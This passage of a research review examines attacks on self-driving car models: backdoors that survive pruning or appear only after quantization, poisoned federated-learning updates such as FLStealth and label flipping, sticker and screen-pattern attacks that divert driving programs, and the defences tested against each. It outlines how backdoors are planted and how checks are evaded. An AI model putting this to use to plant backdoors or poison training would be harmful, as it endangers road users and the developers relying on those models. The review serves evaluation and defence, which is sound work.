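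Checks on individual inputs can also miss backdoors. A method called STRIP blends an image with others and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. This relies on the trigger determining the whole answer, but in a street scene the trigger may change only how the model labels one car's pixels, while the rest of the answer varies normally. In their study of segmentation backdoors, Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP and two other input checks to driving images and tested them against their own attacks. The AUC ranged from 0.43 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

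### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes the parts of a network that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data to try to overwrite the backdoor. But clean images don't contain the trigger, so the model is never penalised for how it responds to it, and fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place.

The table shows results from two driving studies. For lane detection, success is the share of lane points that follow the attacker's false lanes. For segmentation, it is the share of targeted pixels assigned the attacker's class, and the ranges cover six attacks.

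| Defence | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes: fine-tuning on clean data | 74% | 64% |
| Lanes: pruning 50 of 512 neurons in one layer | 74% | 74% |
| Lanes: pruning 400 of 512 neurons | 74% | 16% |
| Segmentation: fine-tuning on 10% clean data | 91–98% | 49–58% |
| Segmentation: pruning 10% of channels in one layer | 91–98% | 89–98% |
| Segmentation: removing suspicious examples and retraining | 91–98% | 78–91% |

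Heavy pruning stopped most of the lane attack but reduced accuracy on clean images from 74 to 21 percent, which made the detector useless. Fine-tuning the segmentation model helped much more with more clean data. With only 1 percent, attack success barely changed.

The last defence in the table relies on a model learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the two groups overlapped too much to separate. Training a model from scratch on verified data would avoid the old backdoor, but the developer would first have to verify the data. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

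### Backdoors that compression activates

Developers often compress a model to make it faster and smaller on edge hardware. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits:

compressed weight = s × round(weight / s)

where s is the step between neighbouring values. These rounding errors normally have little effect because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 weights and the step is 0.01. Random rounding typically changes the total by about 0.09. If an attacker sets every weight just above the midpoint between two values, all of them round up and the total changes by 5.

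In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) used this effect to train models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after compression. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 93 percent to 10 percent, the level of random guessing, when they reduced its weights from 32 bits to 8. An accuracy test on the compressed model would reveal that attack but not their backdoor version, which stayed accurate on images without the trigger.

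Tian and colleagues achieved similar results with both quantization and pruning, and their attack success rate was above 90 percent in most settings. These studies are several years old, but *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reproduced Hong and colleagues' attack. The backdoor was again inactive at full precision, and its success rate exceeded 90 percent at 8 bits.

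An attacker normally has to control the model's training to plant such a backdoor, so a dishonest supplier is a more likely source than a labelling contractor. Knowing which compression method the developer will use also helps the attacker, so *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an insider who knows the method from an outsider who publishes a model and can only target common defaults.

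A tampered compression tool can add a backdoor to a clean model. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this by changing only which weights the tool rounded up and which it rounded down. The tool used 512 ordinary images, which developers routinely supply for calibration. The table shows results on a standard set of small images, with accuracy changes in percentage points relative to normal compression.

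| Network | Attack success, 4 bits | Accuracy change, 4 bits | Attack success, 8 bits | Accuracy change, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88% | −0.2 | 35% | −3.2 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | −0.6 | 61% | −0.6 |
| ViT | 100% | +0.9 | 99% | −0.3 |

The attack was weaker at 8 bits on two of the networks because smaller steps leave less room to manipulate the weights. Testing the original model cannot reveal this backdoor because it does not exist until the compression tool runs. A developer could compare the weights before and after compression, but some legitimate tools also use unusual rounding to preserve accuracy, so finding it does not prove tampering.

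Tian and colleagues recommend testing the model in the form in which it will run, which is necessary but may not be enough. In Pandey and Ye's experiment, Neural Cleanse missed both backdoors after 8-bit compression, although the triggers still worked more than 99 percent of the time. On the compressed model they examined, its search gave exactly the same patch size, 27.9, for every class. This suggests that the search had broken down, so a different search method might still find the backdoor. Until such methods are reliable, a developer has reason to test both the full-precision and compressed versions. Testing the full-precision model can find an ordinary backdoor, but only a test of the compressed model can find one that compression activates.

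Of the countermeasures Hong and colleagues examined, only retraining consistently removed the attack, and retraining just the final layer was not enough. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes removing these backdoors by arithmetic on the model's weights. The compression experiments used general image classifiers, a traffic sign classifier and language models, so they do not show how well the attacks would work on a complete driving network.

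### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence guarantees that poisoning cannot change a particular answer, as long as the attacker alters no more than a stated number of examples. One approach divides the training data into k separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, then t poisoned examples cannot change the result when

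a − b > 2 × t

To guarantee a result against t poisoned examples, the developer needs more than 2t models, even if they all agree. At a poisoning rate p, each model can therefore learn from fewer than 1 / (2p) examples. At 5 percent, that is fewer than ten, however large the dataset. With 28,130 training sequences, as in Shuai and colleagues' study, the guarantee would take more than 2,800 models, each trained on too few sequences to be of any use for driving.

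The guarantee is more realistic against a few poisoned examples in a very large dataset. If 250 of 40 million frames were poisoned, the frames could be divided among 501 models, about 80,000 each. These models would probably be less accurate than one model trained on everything, and a car would have to run all 501 within its deadline. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task, and the lane, segmentation and world-model studies did not measure it. A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that poisoning did not change the vote.

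Voting also requires a fixed set of answers, such as types of traffic sign, and path planning has no such set. If half the models steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average of their paths leads straight into it.

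## What if vehicles train a shared model without pooling their data?

Federated learning trains one model on data from many vehicles without collecting it in one place. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for training on mobile devices, whose data may be too private or too large to upload. For cars, the method avoids sending camera recordings over the mobile network. It also prevents whoever runs the training from seeing the examples the model learns from.

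### One round of training

Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, describe the procedure for a model that recognises road conditions in camera images. A server picks some of the available vehicles at random and sends them the current model. Each vehicle trains the model on its own images, with labels from driver feedback or annotation software, and returns the changed parameters. The server then averages the returned models:

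new model = Σ (nᵢ / n) × modelᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of training examples on vehicle i and n is the total for all vehicles in the round. The server sends out the new model and the cycle repeats, 60 times in their experiments. A roadside unit could do the averaging for the cars in its area.

An attacker can exploit the weights by overstating how many images its vehicle has, because the server cannot count them. If ten cars have 1,000 images each and one claims 9,000, its weight rises from 10 to 50 percent. For this reason, the same researchers gave every vehicle equal weight in later work.

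One network in that later work is about 43 megabytes, which a car can upload in 7 to 34 seconds at typical 5G speeds. No braking decision depends on the upload, so a server has far more time to check an update than a car has to check a sensor reading.

### False data and false updates

An attacker who controls a vehicle can falsify its training data, for example by relabelling every flooded road as dry (label flipping), and then let the training run normally. This takes little computing power and no knowledge of the network. An attacker who controls the training software can also replace the result of the training with any parameters they like. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) points out that changing the update directly can reproduce the effect of any poisoned dataset, so this method allows more than falsifying the data.

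The server receives only each vehicle's parameters, often millions of numbers, each of which may depend on all of that vehicle's images. Collecting the images would give up the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, and a valid digital signature does not show that the labels are correct. The server therefore has to compare the updates with one another or test the models they produce.

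### Averages that resist outliers

Suppose nine honest vehicles each send an update that raises one parameter by 1, and an attacker sends −41. The mean is

(9 × 1 − 41) / 10 = −3.2

so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, and more than three times as far as the honest vehicles would have moved it. An attacker who knows the other updates can produce any mean T by sending 10T − 9.

The median of the ten updates is 1, however extreme the attacker's value is. A trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values before averaging, which also gives 1. Distance-based rules such as Krum compare whole updates. Krum adds up the distances from each update to the others and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Here an honest update has a total of 42 and the attacker's has 378, so Krum keeps an honest one.

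Real updates vary, and an attacker can hide within that variation. Suppose seven honest vehicles send values from 0.7 to 1.3 in steps of 0.1, and three attackers each send 0.7.

| Rule | Seven honest vehicles | With three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean, three removed from each end | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 or 0.9 |

The attackers' value is identical to an honest one, so a rule based only on this value cannot tell them apart. In this example, the median and trimmed mean shift further than the ordinary mean, but they still limit the damage because three attackers cannot push either result below 0.7. Small shifts in the same direction can add up over many rounds, although honest vehicles will partly correct them.

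Garg and colleagues designed an attack, FLStealth, that looks for a harmful update close to an honest one. It first trains an honest model, then a second model that minimises

difference from the honest model − κ × prediction error

where a smaller κ keeps the second model closer to the first. They tested it on a network that predicts a car's path from a camera image, using recordings from 14 European countries. Four of 40 simulated vehicles were malicious, and the server picked ten vehicles at random for each of 30 rounds. The table shows the final model's average prediction error, where lower is better.

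| Server's rule | No attack | Falsified training paths | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 3.1 | 7.9 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 million |
| Krum | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Test on the server's own data | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The errors can become this large because FLStealth averages the difference over all parameters, so a few parameters can change enormously. The trimmed mean also removed only two updates from each end, and with random selection there is about a 72 percent chance that at least one of the 30 rounds includes three or more attackers. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so a few disastrous runs may account for much of the 3.3 million.

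In the last defence, the server uses its own recordings to test each returned model and rejects the four with the largest errors. This worked well, but the researchers had given the server the number of attackers. The defence would probably miss a backdoor unless the server's recordings contained the trigger. Garg and colleagues report that common defences were largely ineffective against their own backdoor attack.

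### When an honest car looks like an attacker

These 2024 experiments divided the images among the vehicles at random, so each had a similar mix. Real cars drive in different cities and weather, often with different sensors. In the earlier example, the −41 could have come from the only car that had driven on ice. Taking the median would then discard the only update that reflected icy roads. A more tolerant rule would keep that update but would also accept more malicious ones.

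In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) measured how uneven data affects an attack in which 30 percent of vehicles relabelled standing water as dry road. Without a defence, one network mistook 18.5 percent of the water images for dry road when every vehicle had a similar mix of road conditions, and 33 percent when the mixes differed most.

Krum works poorly with such differences because it keeps one vehicle's model and discards the others. In the 2025 study, one network under attack was 82 percent accurate overall with ordinary averaging and 71 percent with Krum.

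A defence can try to allow for each vehicle's conditions. In *AntiFLipper* (2025), vehicles report the model's accuracy on their own data, and the server compares it with the accuracy it expects for that mix of labels. In a test on general images with 40 percent of participants malicious, the method found every attacker and raised no false alarms. But an attacker who falsifies labels could also falsify the reported accuracy. According to the same paper, label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size, so limiting the size of updates may not stop it.

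### Label flipping on road images

The 2025 study simulated 40 vehicles using real images from vehicle cameras. Eight of the vehicles took part in each round. In three tests, the attackers relabelled standing water as dry road, gravel as asphalt, and severely uneven road as smooth. The table shows how often one network then recognised the true condition when the server used ordinary averaging.

| Malicious vehicles | Standing water | Gravel | Severely uneven road |
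|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 81% | 72% |
| 20% | 68% | 69% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 65% | 53% |
| 40% | 55% | 50% | 36% |

Overall accuracy in the water test fell only from 87 to 83 percent, so a developer who checked just that figure could miss the attack. With 40 percent of vehicles malicious, the researchers' own defence raised the three figures in the last row to 62, 73 and 46 percent. They concluded that the problem needed further work before deployment.

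Their 2026 defence, FedTrident, did much better. It examines the parameters in the network's last layer for each possible answer. If attackers relabel water as dry, their updates and the honest ones pull the parameters for those two answers in opposite directions. FedTrident finds the two answers with the strongest conflict, sorts the updates into two groups and rejects the more tightly clustered group. Each rejection also lowers the vehicle's trust rating. When the rating reaches zero, FedTrident excludes the vehicle and subtracts its past contributions from the model.

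The team simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, and averaged the results over six networks and the same three attacks. DEFEND is the team's previous defence.

| Situation | Hazard recognised | Hazard mistaken for the attacker's safer class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76% | 5% | 80% |
| Attack, ordinary averaging | 33% | 41% | 71% |
| Attack, DEFEND | 72% | 8% | 77% |
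| Attack, FedTrident | 81% | 3% | 79% |

The model defended by FedTrident recognised hazards more often than the unattacked model, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower. The defence may therefore have made the model more likely to report a hazard, as well as removing the attackers' influence.

Sorting updates into exactly two groups also means that one group is rejected even when every vehicle is honest, a problem the researchers had warned about in 2025. Under FedTrident's settings, a new vehicle is excluded after three rejections in a row, so an honest car in unusual conditions could be excluded and have its contributions removed.

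Label flipping is not always this effective. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which used images unrelated to driving, label flipping had little effect unless most examples of the targeted class had false labels. That experiment kept most of the network fixed, so averaging gave roughly the same result as training on all the data together. In the road experiments, hazard recognition fell by more than half even though only about 30 percent of the hazard labels were false. Uneven data may explain part of the difference, since the attack on water images was weaker when the data were evenly spread.

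*Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ben Chaabene, 2026) describes a much smaller test with three physical model cars, one of them malicious. Accuracy fell from 93.7 to 73.9 percent, and a defence restored it to 92.1 percent. An attacker would probably control a far smaller share of a commercial fleet than one car in three. The thesis also gives slightly different accuracy figures for the same attack in different places, so the result is weak evidence about real fleets.

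### Privacy against inspection

A model update can reveal information about the data behind it, so keeping images on the car does not guarantee privacy. NVIDIA, which makes processors and driving software, offers federated learning tools that hide individual updates so that the server cannot reconstruct training data from them.

Secure aggregation is one way to hide updates. Each pair of vehicles agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The individual updates then look random, but the secret numbers cancel out in the total. In the example with ten vehicles, the server learns that the total is −32 and the mean is −3.2. It cannot tell whether one vehicle sent −41 or all ten sent −3.2, so it cannot calculate a median, trim the extremes or measure distances between updates.

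Ordinary encryption of the connection still lets the server read each vehicle's update, because the server decrypts it on arrival. FedTrident relies on this access to check every update separately and link a vehicle's updates from round to round, which gives the server more information than secure aggregation would allow.

A compromise is to hide individual updates within small groups and take the median of the group averages. If the ten vehicles form five pairs, four pairs average 1 and the attacker's pair averages −20, so the median is still 1. Larger groups give more privacy but are more likely to include an attacker. If 30 percent of a large fleet is malicious, a random group of five has only a 17 percent chance of containing no attackers.

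### Who trains driving models this way?

The clearest public evidence of deployment comes from NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers. Its *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, published in October 2024, describes a system that had been in production for over a year. The company had used it to train and release about a dozen driving models, including ones that detect traffic signs, predict movement and choose the car's path. Most performed at least as well as models trained on local data alone.

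The participants in NVIDIA's system are two training systems in different countries, not individual cars. According to an NVIDIA conference page (2024), the project combined sensor data from China and the United States. The method lets the company use both datasets without moving the recordings across borders.

NVIDIA's server also collects updates from one participant at a time instead of averaging them. A median would not help with only two participants, because the median of two values is their mean. However, someone who hacks a single car cannot submit an update directly. The attacker would have to corrupt the data or software at a training site, much as in ordinary data poisoning.

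Garg and colleagues reported in 2024 that Toyota and Ford were exploring federated learning for tasks such as object detection and turn-signal prediction. This does not establish that either company trains its driving models on customers' cars.

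## Do these attacks work on complete vehicles and public roads?

When an attack makes a detector miss a pedestrian in one camera image, the car may still brake, because its tracking software keeps a record of the pedestrian from earlier images and its LiDAR may still detect them. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research showing that an attack can cause detection errors more than 70 percent of the time and still have no effect on the complete driving system.

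### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

An error usually has to last. Suppose the tracking software works at 10 frames per second and remembers an object for one second after the last detection. To make the car forget a pedestrian, the attacker has to hide the person in ten frames in a row. If the attack works in a share s of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it works in all of any given ten is

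s¹⁰

That is about 3 percent when s is 70 percent, and 35 percent when s is 90 percent. Real failures tend to cluster, which makes long runs more common than these figures suggest, but the attack still has to be far more reliable than one that needs to fool the detector only once. Zhang and colleagues' review of 121 papers gives an example from prediction software, where sustaining an error over six frames was substantially harder than causing it in one.

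The error also has to be close to the car's path. A phantom 80 metres away may cause no reaction, while one 10 metres ahead can cause hard braking. But nearby objects are the hardest to fake or hide, because they return more LiDAR points and fill more of the camera image. According to the review, it is difficult to create a phantom within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR. An attacker could instead try to make the car's prediction software forecast a collision with a more distant phantom, but would have to control the phantom precisely over many frames.

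Other errors matter only in particular situations, which the attacker has to create or wait for. A car that misses a stop sign causes a collision only if somebody is crossing, and a delayed detection matters most when the gap between two vehicles is shrinking quickly.

Details of the driving software can also stop an attack. Baidu's Apollo uses its neural prediction network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise assumes vehicles will follow their lanes. It also smooths each object's past movement and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. In one attack, researchers made a prediction network expect a parked car to move by placing objects around the car. Apollo would not have predicted any movement for that car.

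The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests against sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. The other 55 might still work against such a system, since some attacks do get past fusion, but their published success rates do not show that they would.

Processing after detection does not always protect a self-driving car. In a demonstration on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the nearby car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The nearby car's predicted path disappeared, even though the detector had detected it throughout.

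The review leaves out end-to-end driving and attacks on the networks that connect vehicles. For each paper, two experts separately worked out how an error could spread, then agreed on a result. The review therefore offers a careful judgement of which attacks are plausible but doesn't measure how often they succeed.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Attacking a commercial car is harder than attacking a research model because the manufacturer keeps the software secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and designed each one on two publicly available detectors, which gave six versions. They drove each car past the altered signs three times per version.

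An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The table also shows whether the car kept a sign in memory after the researchers showed it for 1 to 3 seconds and then removed it for up to a minute.

| Car and sign | Attack versions that worked | Remembered the removed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
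| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful versions worked in all three runs, so stickers designed without access to a car's software can reliably defeat one of the car's functions. But neither worked on the same car's speed-limit recognition or on any other car. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original studies transferred their attacks between detectors.

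Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the difference. Three of the cars stored a sign's type and location until they had driven past it, however long that took. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To invent a sign, it has to work only once. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds independently at each with probability s, the chances are

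hiding a sign: sⁿ

inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working at each of five moments, hiding an object at all five succeeds 3 percent of the time, while inventing one at least once succeeds 97 percent of the time. When earlier results were recalculated with memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

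But memory cannot be the whole explanation. Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted every attack, while Car 2 remembered stop signs and was the only car the stickers fooled. Differences between the cars' own detectors and the public ones probably also mattered.

The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any one combination, because the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). The 84 unsuccessful runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate assumes that all of a brand's models behave like the one they tested.

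The road tests did not include invented signs, which the calculation suggests are the greater danger. An older study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that specially designed signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, but this is weak evidence about current cars. The four newer cars are driver-assistance models that display signs to the driver, so the tests do not show how a robotaxi with a detailed map would respond.

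### Stopping and steering a complete driving program

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches in a simulated city against three complete driving programs. They left each program's code unchanged, including the parts that process the neural network's output.

Patches designed to stop the car often worked on more than one program. Steering the car out of its lane was harder because a wrong prediction had to pass through several more steps. The networks in two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns those points into steering. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, both programs ignore them and steer towards the target. A patch could therefore make the network predict a false path without making the car follow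 it.

The three programs date from 2021 and 2022 and use cameras but not LiDAR. The researchers know of no deployed vehicle that uses them. The attacker had full access to the camera network's parameters, so even the successful attacks do not show what an outsider could do to a commercial car.

### Leading a car to the wrong place

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, a system that displays patterns on a screen at the back of a car driving in front of the victim. Unlike a printed patch, the display can change when the victim corrects its course. A rear-facing camera records how the victim responds, and software chooses the next pattern from a set prepared in advance for different steering directions. If the victim turns too little, the screen shows a pattern that makes it turn more.

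The attacker aims to lead the victim vehicle to a chosen destination while it appears to drive normally. The researchers simulated 39 false routes for each of two driving programs, TCP and the newer SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. They counted a diversion as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit.

| Junctions on the false route | SimLingo diverted | TCP diverted |
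|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Longer diversions failed more often because the victim kept trying to return to its planned route. If each junction carried an 8 percent risk of failure, about 78 percent of attacks would still be working after three junctions and 43 percent after ten. An attacker who only needs to divert a car by a few streets would therefore have a better chance of success.

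Some attacks failed because the simulation software crashed, and others because red lights, traffic or narrow roads kept the attacker from staying in front. In a separate test of one route under 14 weather and lighting conditions, the victim failed to complete the false route in two conditions with heavy rain and one with glare from a low sun. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful diversions of TCP on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In four of the five attacks that failed with the defence in place, the victim still completed 98 to 99 percent of the false route.

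TCP is also one of the programs whose GPS rule could override the effect of Wong and colleagues' patches. JackZebra may have got past such corrections because it kept adjusting the pattern. But the two studies used different simulator versions and routes, so their results can't be compared directly.

The physical test was much more modest, using small model cars indoors and a phone as the screen. The researchers programmed the victim car to drive straight ahead. When the pattern changed, the car's steering shifted in the intended direction 83 percent of the time in one room and every time in the other. The car had no destination, so the test did not show whether the attack could divert a journey.

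Neither the simulated victims nor the model car used LiDAR or radar. The study also did not test a monitor that compares the car's position with its planned route, which could reveal a diversion at the first wrong turn. A passenger or the robotaxi company might also notice the diversion. The result is strong evidence that errors can accumulate over a journey in these two programs, but it does little to show that an attacker could divert a commercial robotaxi.

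### Newer planners and real vehicles

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested end-to-end planners on recorded drives and found that physical patches had a narrower effect. In one drive, the patches mainly caused predicted frontal collisions, and no planner left the road or drove the wrong way. Across a larger set of recordings, patches reduced one planner's driving score by at most 3.3 percent. Digital changes to the camera image did far more damage to the same planner, so the patches' small effect does not show that the planner is robust. The effect may be small because it is hard to design one patch for many scenes.

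*ReasonBreak* (2026) examined driving models that produce written reasoning along with a path. In closed-loop tests, altered text inputs led to about three or four additional collisions, depending on which input the attacker changed. Some alterations prevented one failure but caused another, because a small deviation changed what the car encountered afterwards. A single wrong prediction therefore does not reliably predict the outcome of a drive. To carry out the attack, the attacker needs a way to change the text that the model receives.

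Road tests with self-driving software in control have been run at low speeds. The vehicles described earlier that hit an inflatable car or stopped for phantom objects travelled at 5 to 15 km/h and ran open-source software. None of these tests attacked a commercial robotaxi in service. Cost is one reason better evidence is lacking. *AD²* compared attacks only in simulation because a real vehicle would have been expensive and could not easily have covered as many situations.

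### What has happened on public roads

Recent reports of hostile acts against robotaxis describe much cruder methods. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police believe one man threw eggs at Waymo cars at least 30 times after the company began service in Denver in September 2026. He reportedly blocked the cars with his own vehicle and traffic cones. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) adds that the man's car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service.

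Prosecutors initially saw no crime because the eggs had caused no damage, though officials were still investigating in early December. Waymo disagrees that there was no damage, and has had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 for allegedly attacking a Waymo car in the street.

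A car that stops for real cones is working as intended, so blocking it this way requires no false measurement or poisoned model. Egg on a camera or LiDAR cover could interfere with sensing, but the accounts from Denver mention only cleaning and lost service. Those accounts still show that an attacker can exploit a robotaxi's cautious driving without knowing anything about its software.

Deliberate satellite interference has also reached ordinary road vehicles, as in northern Poland, but they were not its target. None of these accounts describes laser spoofing of a robotaxi or a poisoned model in a deployed fleet, though such attacks could have occurred without making the news.

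How much silence proves depends on how many attacks would become public. If attacks occur at random at a rate of r per mile and a share q of them becomes public, the chance of no public report in D miles is

e^(−r × q × D)

Stumpf gives Waymo's total as more than 270 million driverless miles, with 4 million more each week. If none of those miles had produced a public report of laser spoofing, and every attack became public, a rate above about one attack per 90 million miles would be unlikely, because it would leave less than a 5 percent chance of no reports. If only one attack in 100 became public, the limit would be about one per 900,000 miles, or more than four attacks a week at the current mileage.

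The share of attacks that becomes public could easily be small. A phantom that makes a car brake for a second looks like an ordinary detection error to a passenger, and the company holds the sensor recordings that might reveal the cause. A backdoor has no visible effect on the car's driving until someone presents its trigger. The calculation also assumes that attacks occur at a steady rate, but one person with a new method could carry out many in a week.

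### What European rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for approving vehicle types. The European Union has required it for newly registered passenger and goods vehicles since July 2024. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026) lists the main duties. The manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, monitor its vehicle types for threats and weaknesses, and respond to them. Monitoring must continue after the cars are registered. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year and manage the risks from contracted suppliers and service providers.

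The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 helps manufacturers set up such a system. It describes how to monitor for security information, evaluate events, and analyse and manage weaknesses. Researchers' findings can be one source of that information, so a published attack on a manufacturer's LiDAR could start an evaluation even if nobody had used the attack on the road.

The provisions that Medam lists do not mention laser spoofing or data poisoning, and they set no maximum success rate for attacks. The duty to monitor threats would seem to cover a known sensor attack. The duty on suppliers would seem to cover a labelling contractor, but perhaps not a public dataset or a freely downloaded model, which may come with no contract. Both readings are inferences from the provisions' general wording.

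A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, requires a register of the software that each software identification number refers to. The register could help a manufacturer find the cars that run a compromised model. But Medam describes it as a record of software, so it might not show which data trained the model.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of connected products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a weakness. But the Act excludes vehicles that fall under type approval. The European Commission reads it as also excluding parts designed only for those vehicles, though this reading is not binding. The Act therefore probably wouldn't cover a LiDAR made solely for cars, but it would cover a general-purpose LiDAR that also fits other machines.

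Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, gives medium and large vehicle manufacturers 24 hours to report incidents. It regulates companies rather than their cars, so it applies more readily to a break-in at a training data centre than to a laser attack on a car at a junction.

Medam also finds that the maker of a connected accessory has no duty to tell the car's manufacturer about a weakness unless a contract between them requires it. This matters for attacks through the diagnostic port, such as those that misalign camera and LiDAR data, because another company's plug-in device could give an attacker access.

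These rules do not govern the robotaxis in Denver or Los Angeles, which operate under US law.

### What outsiders can check

A buyer can learn from type approval that the manufacturer has a process for handling cybersecurity, but not how often a given attack succeeds against the car. Medam lists no duty for vehicle manufacturers to publish their yearly reports, the results of sensor attack tests or their checks for poisoned data. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to public authorities, and makers do not have to publish the weaknesses they fix until December 2027.

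Independent tests fill part of this gap, but buyers can't always learn from them which car is vulnerable. Wang and colleagues reported the stop-sign weakness to the manufacturer of Car 2 and agreed to keep the tested cars anonymous. Their paper names five models, including one they did not test, but does not identify which one missed the sign.
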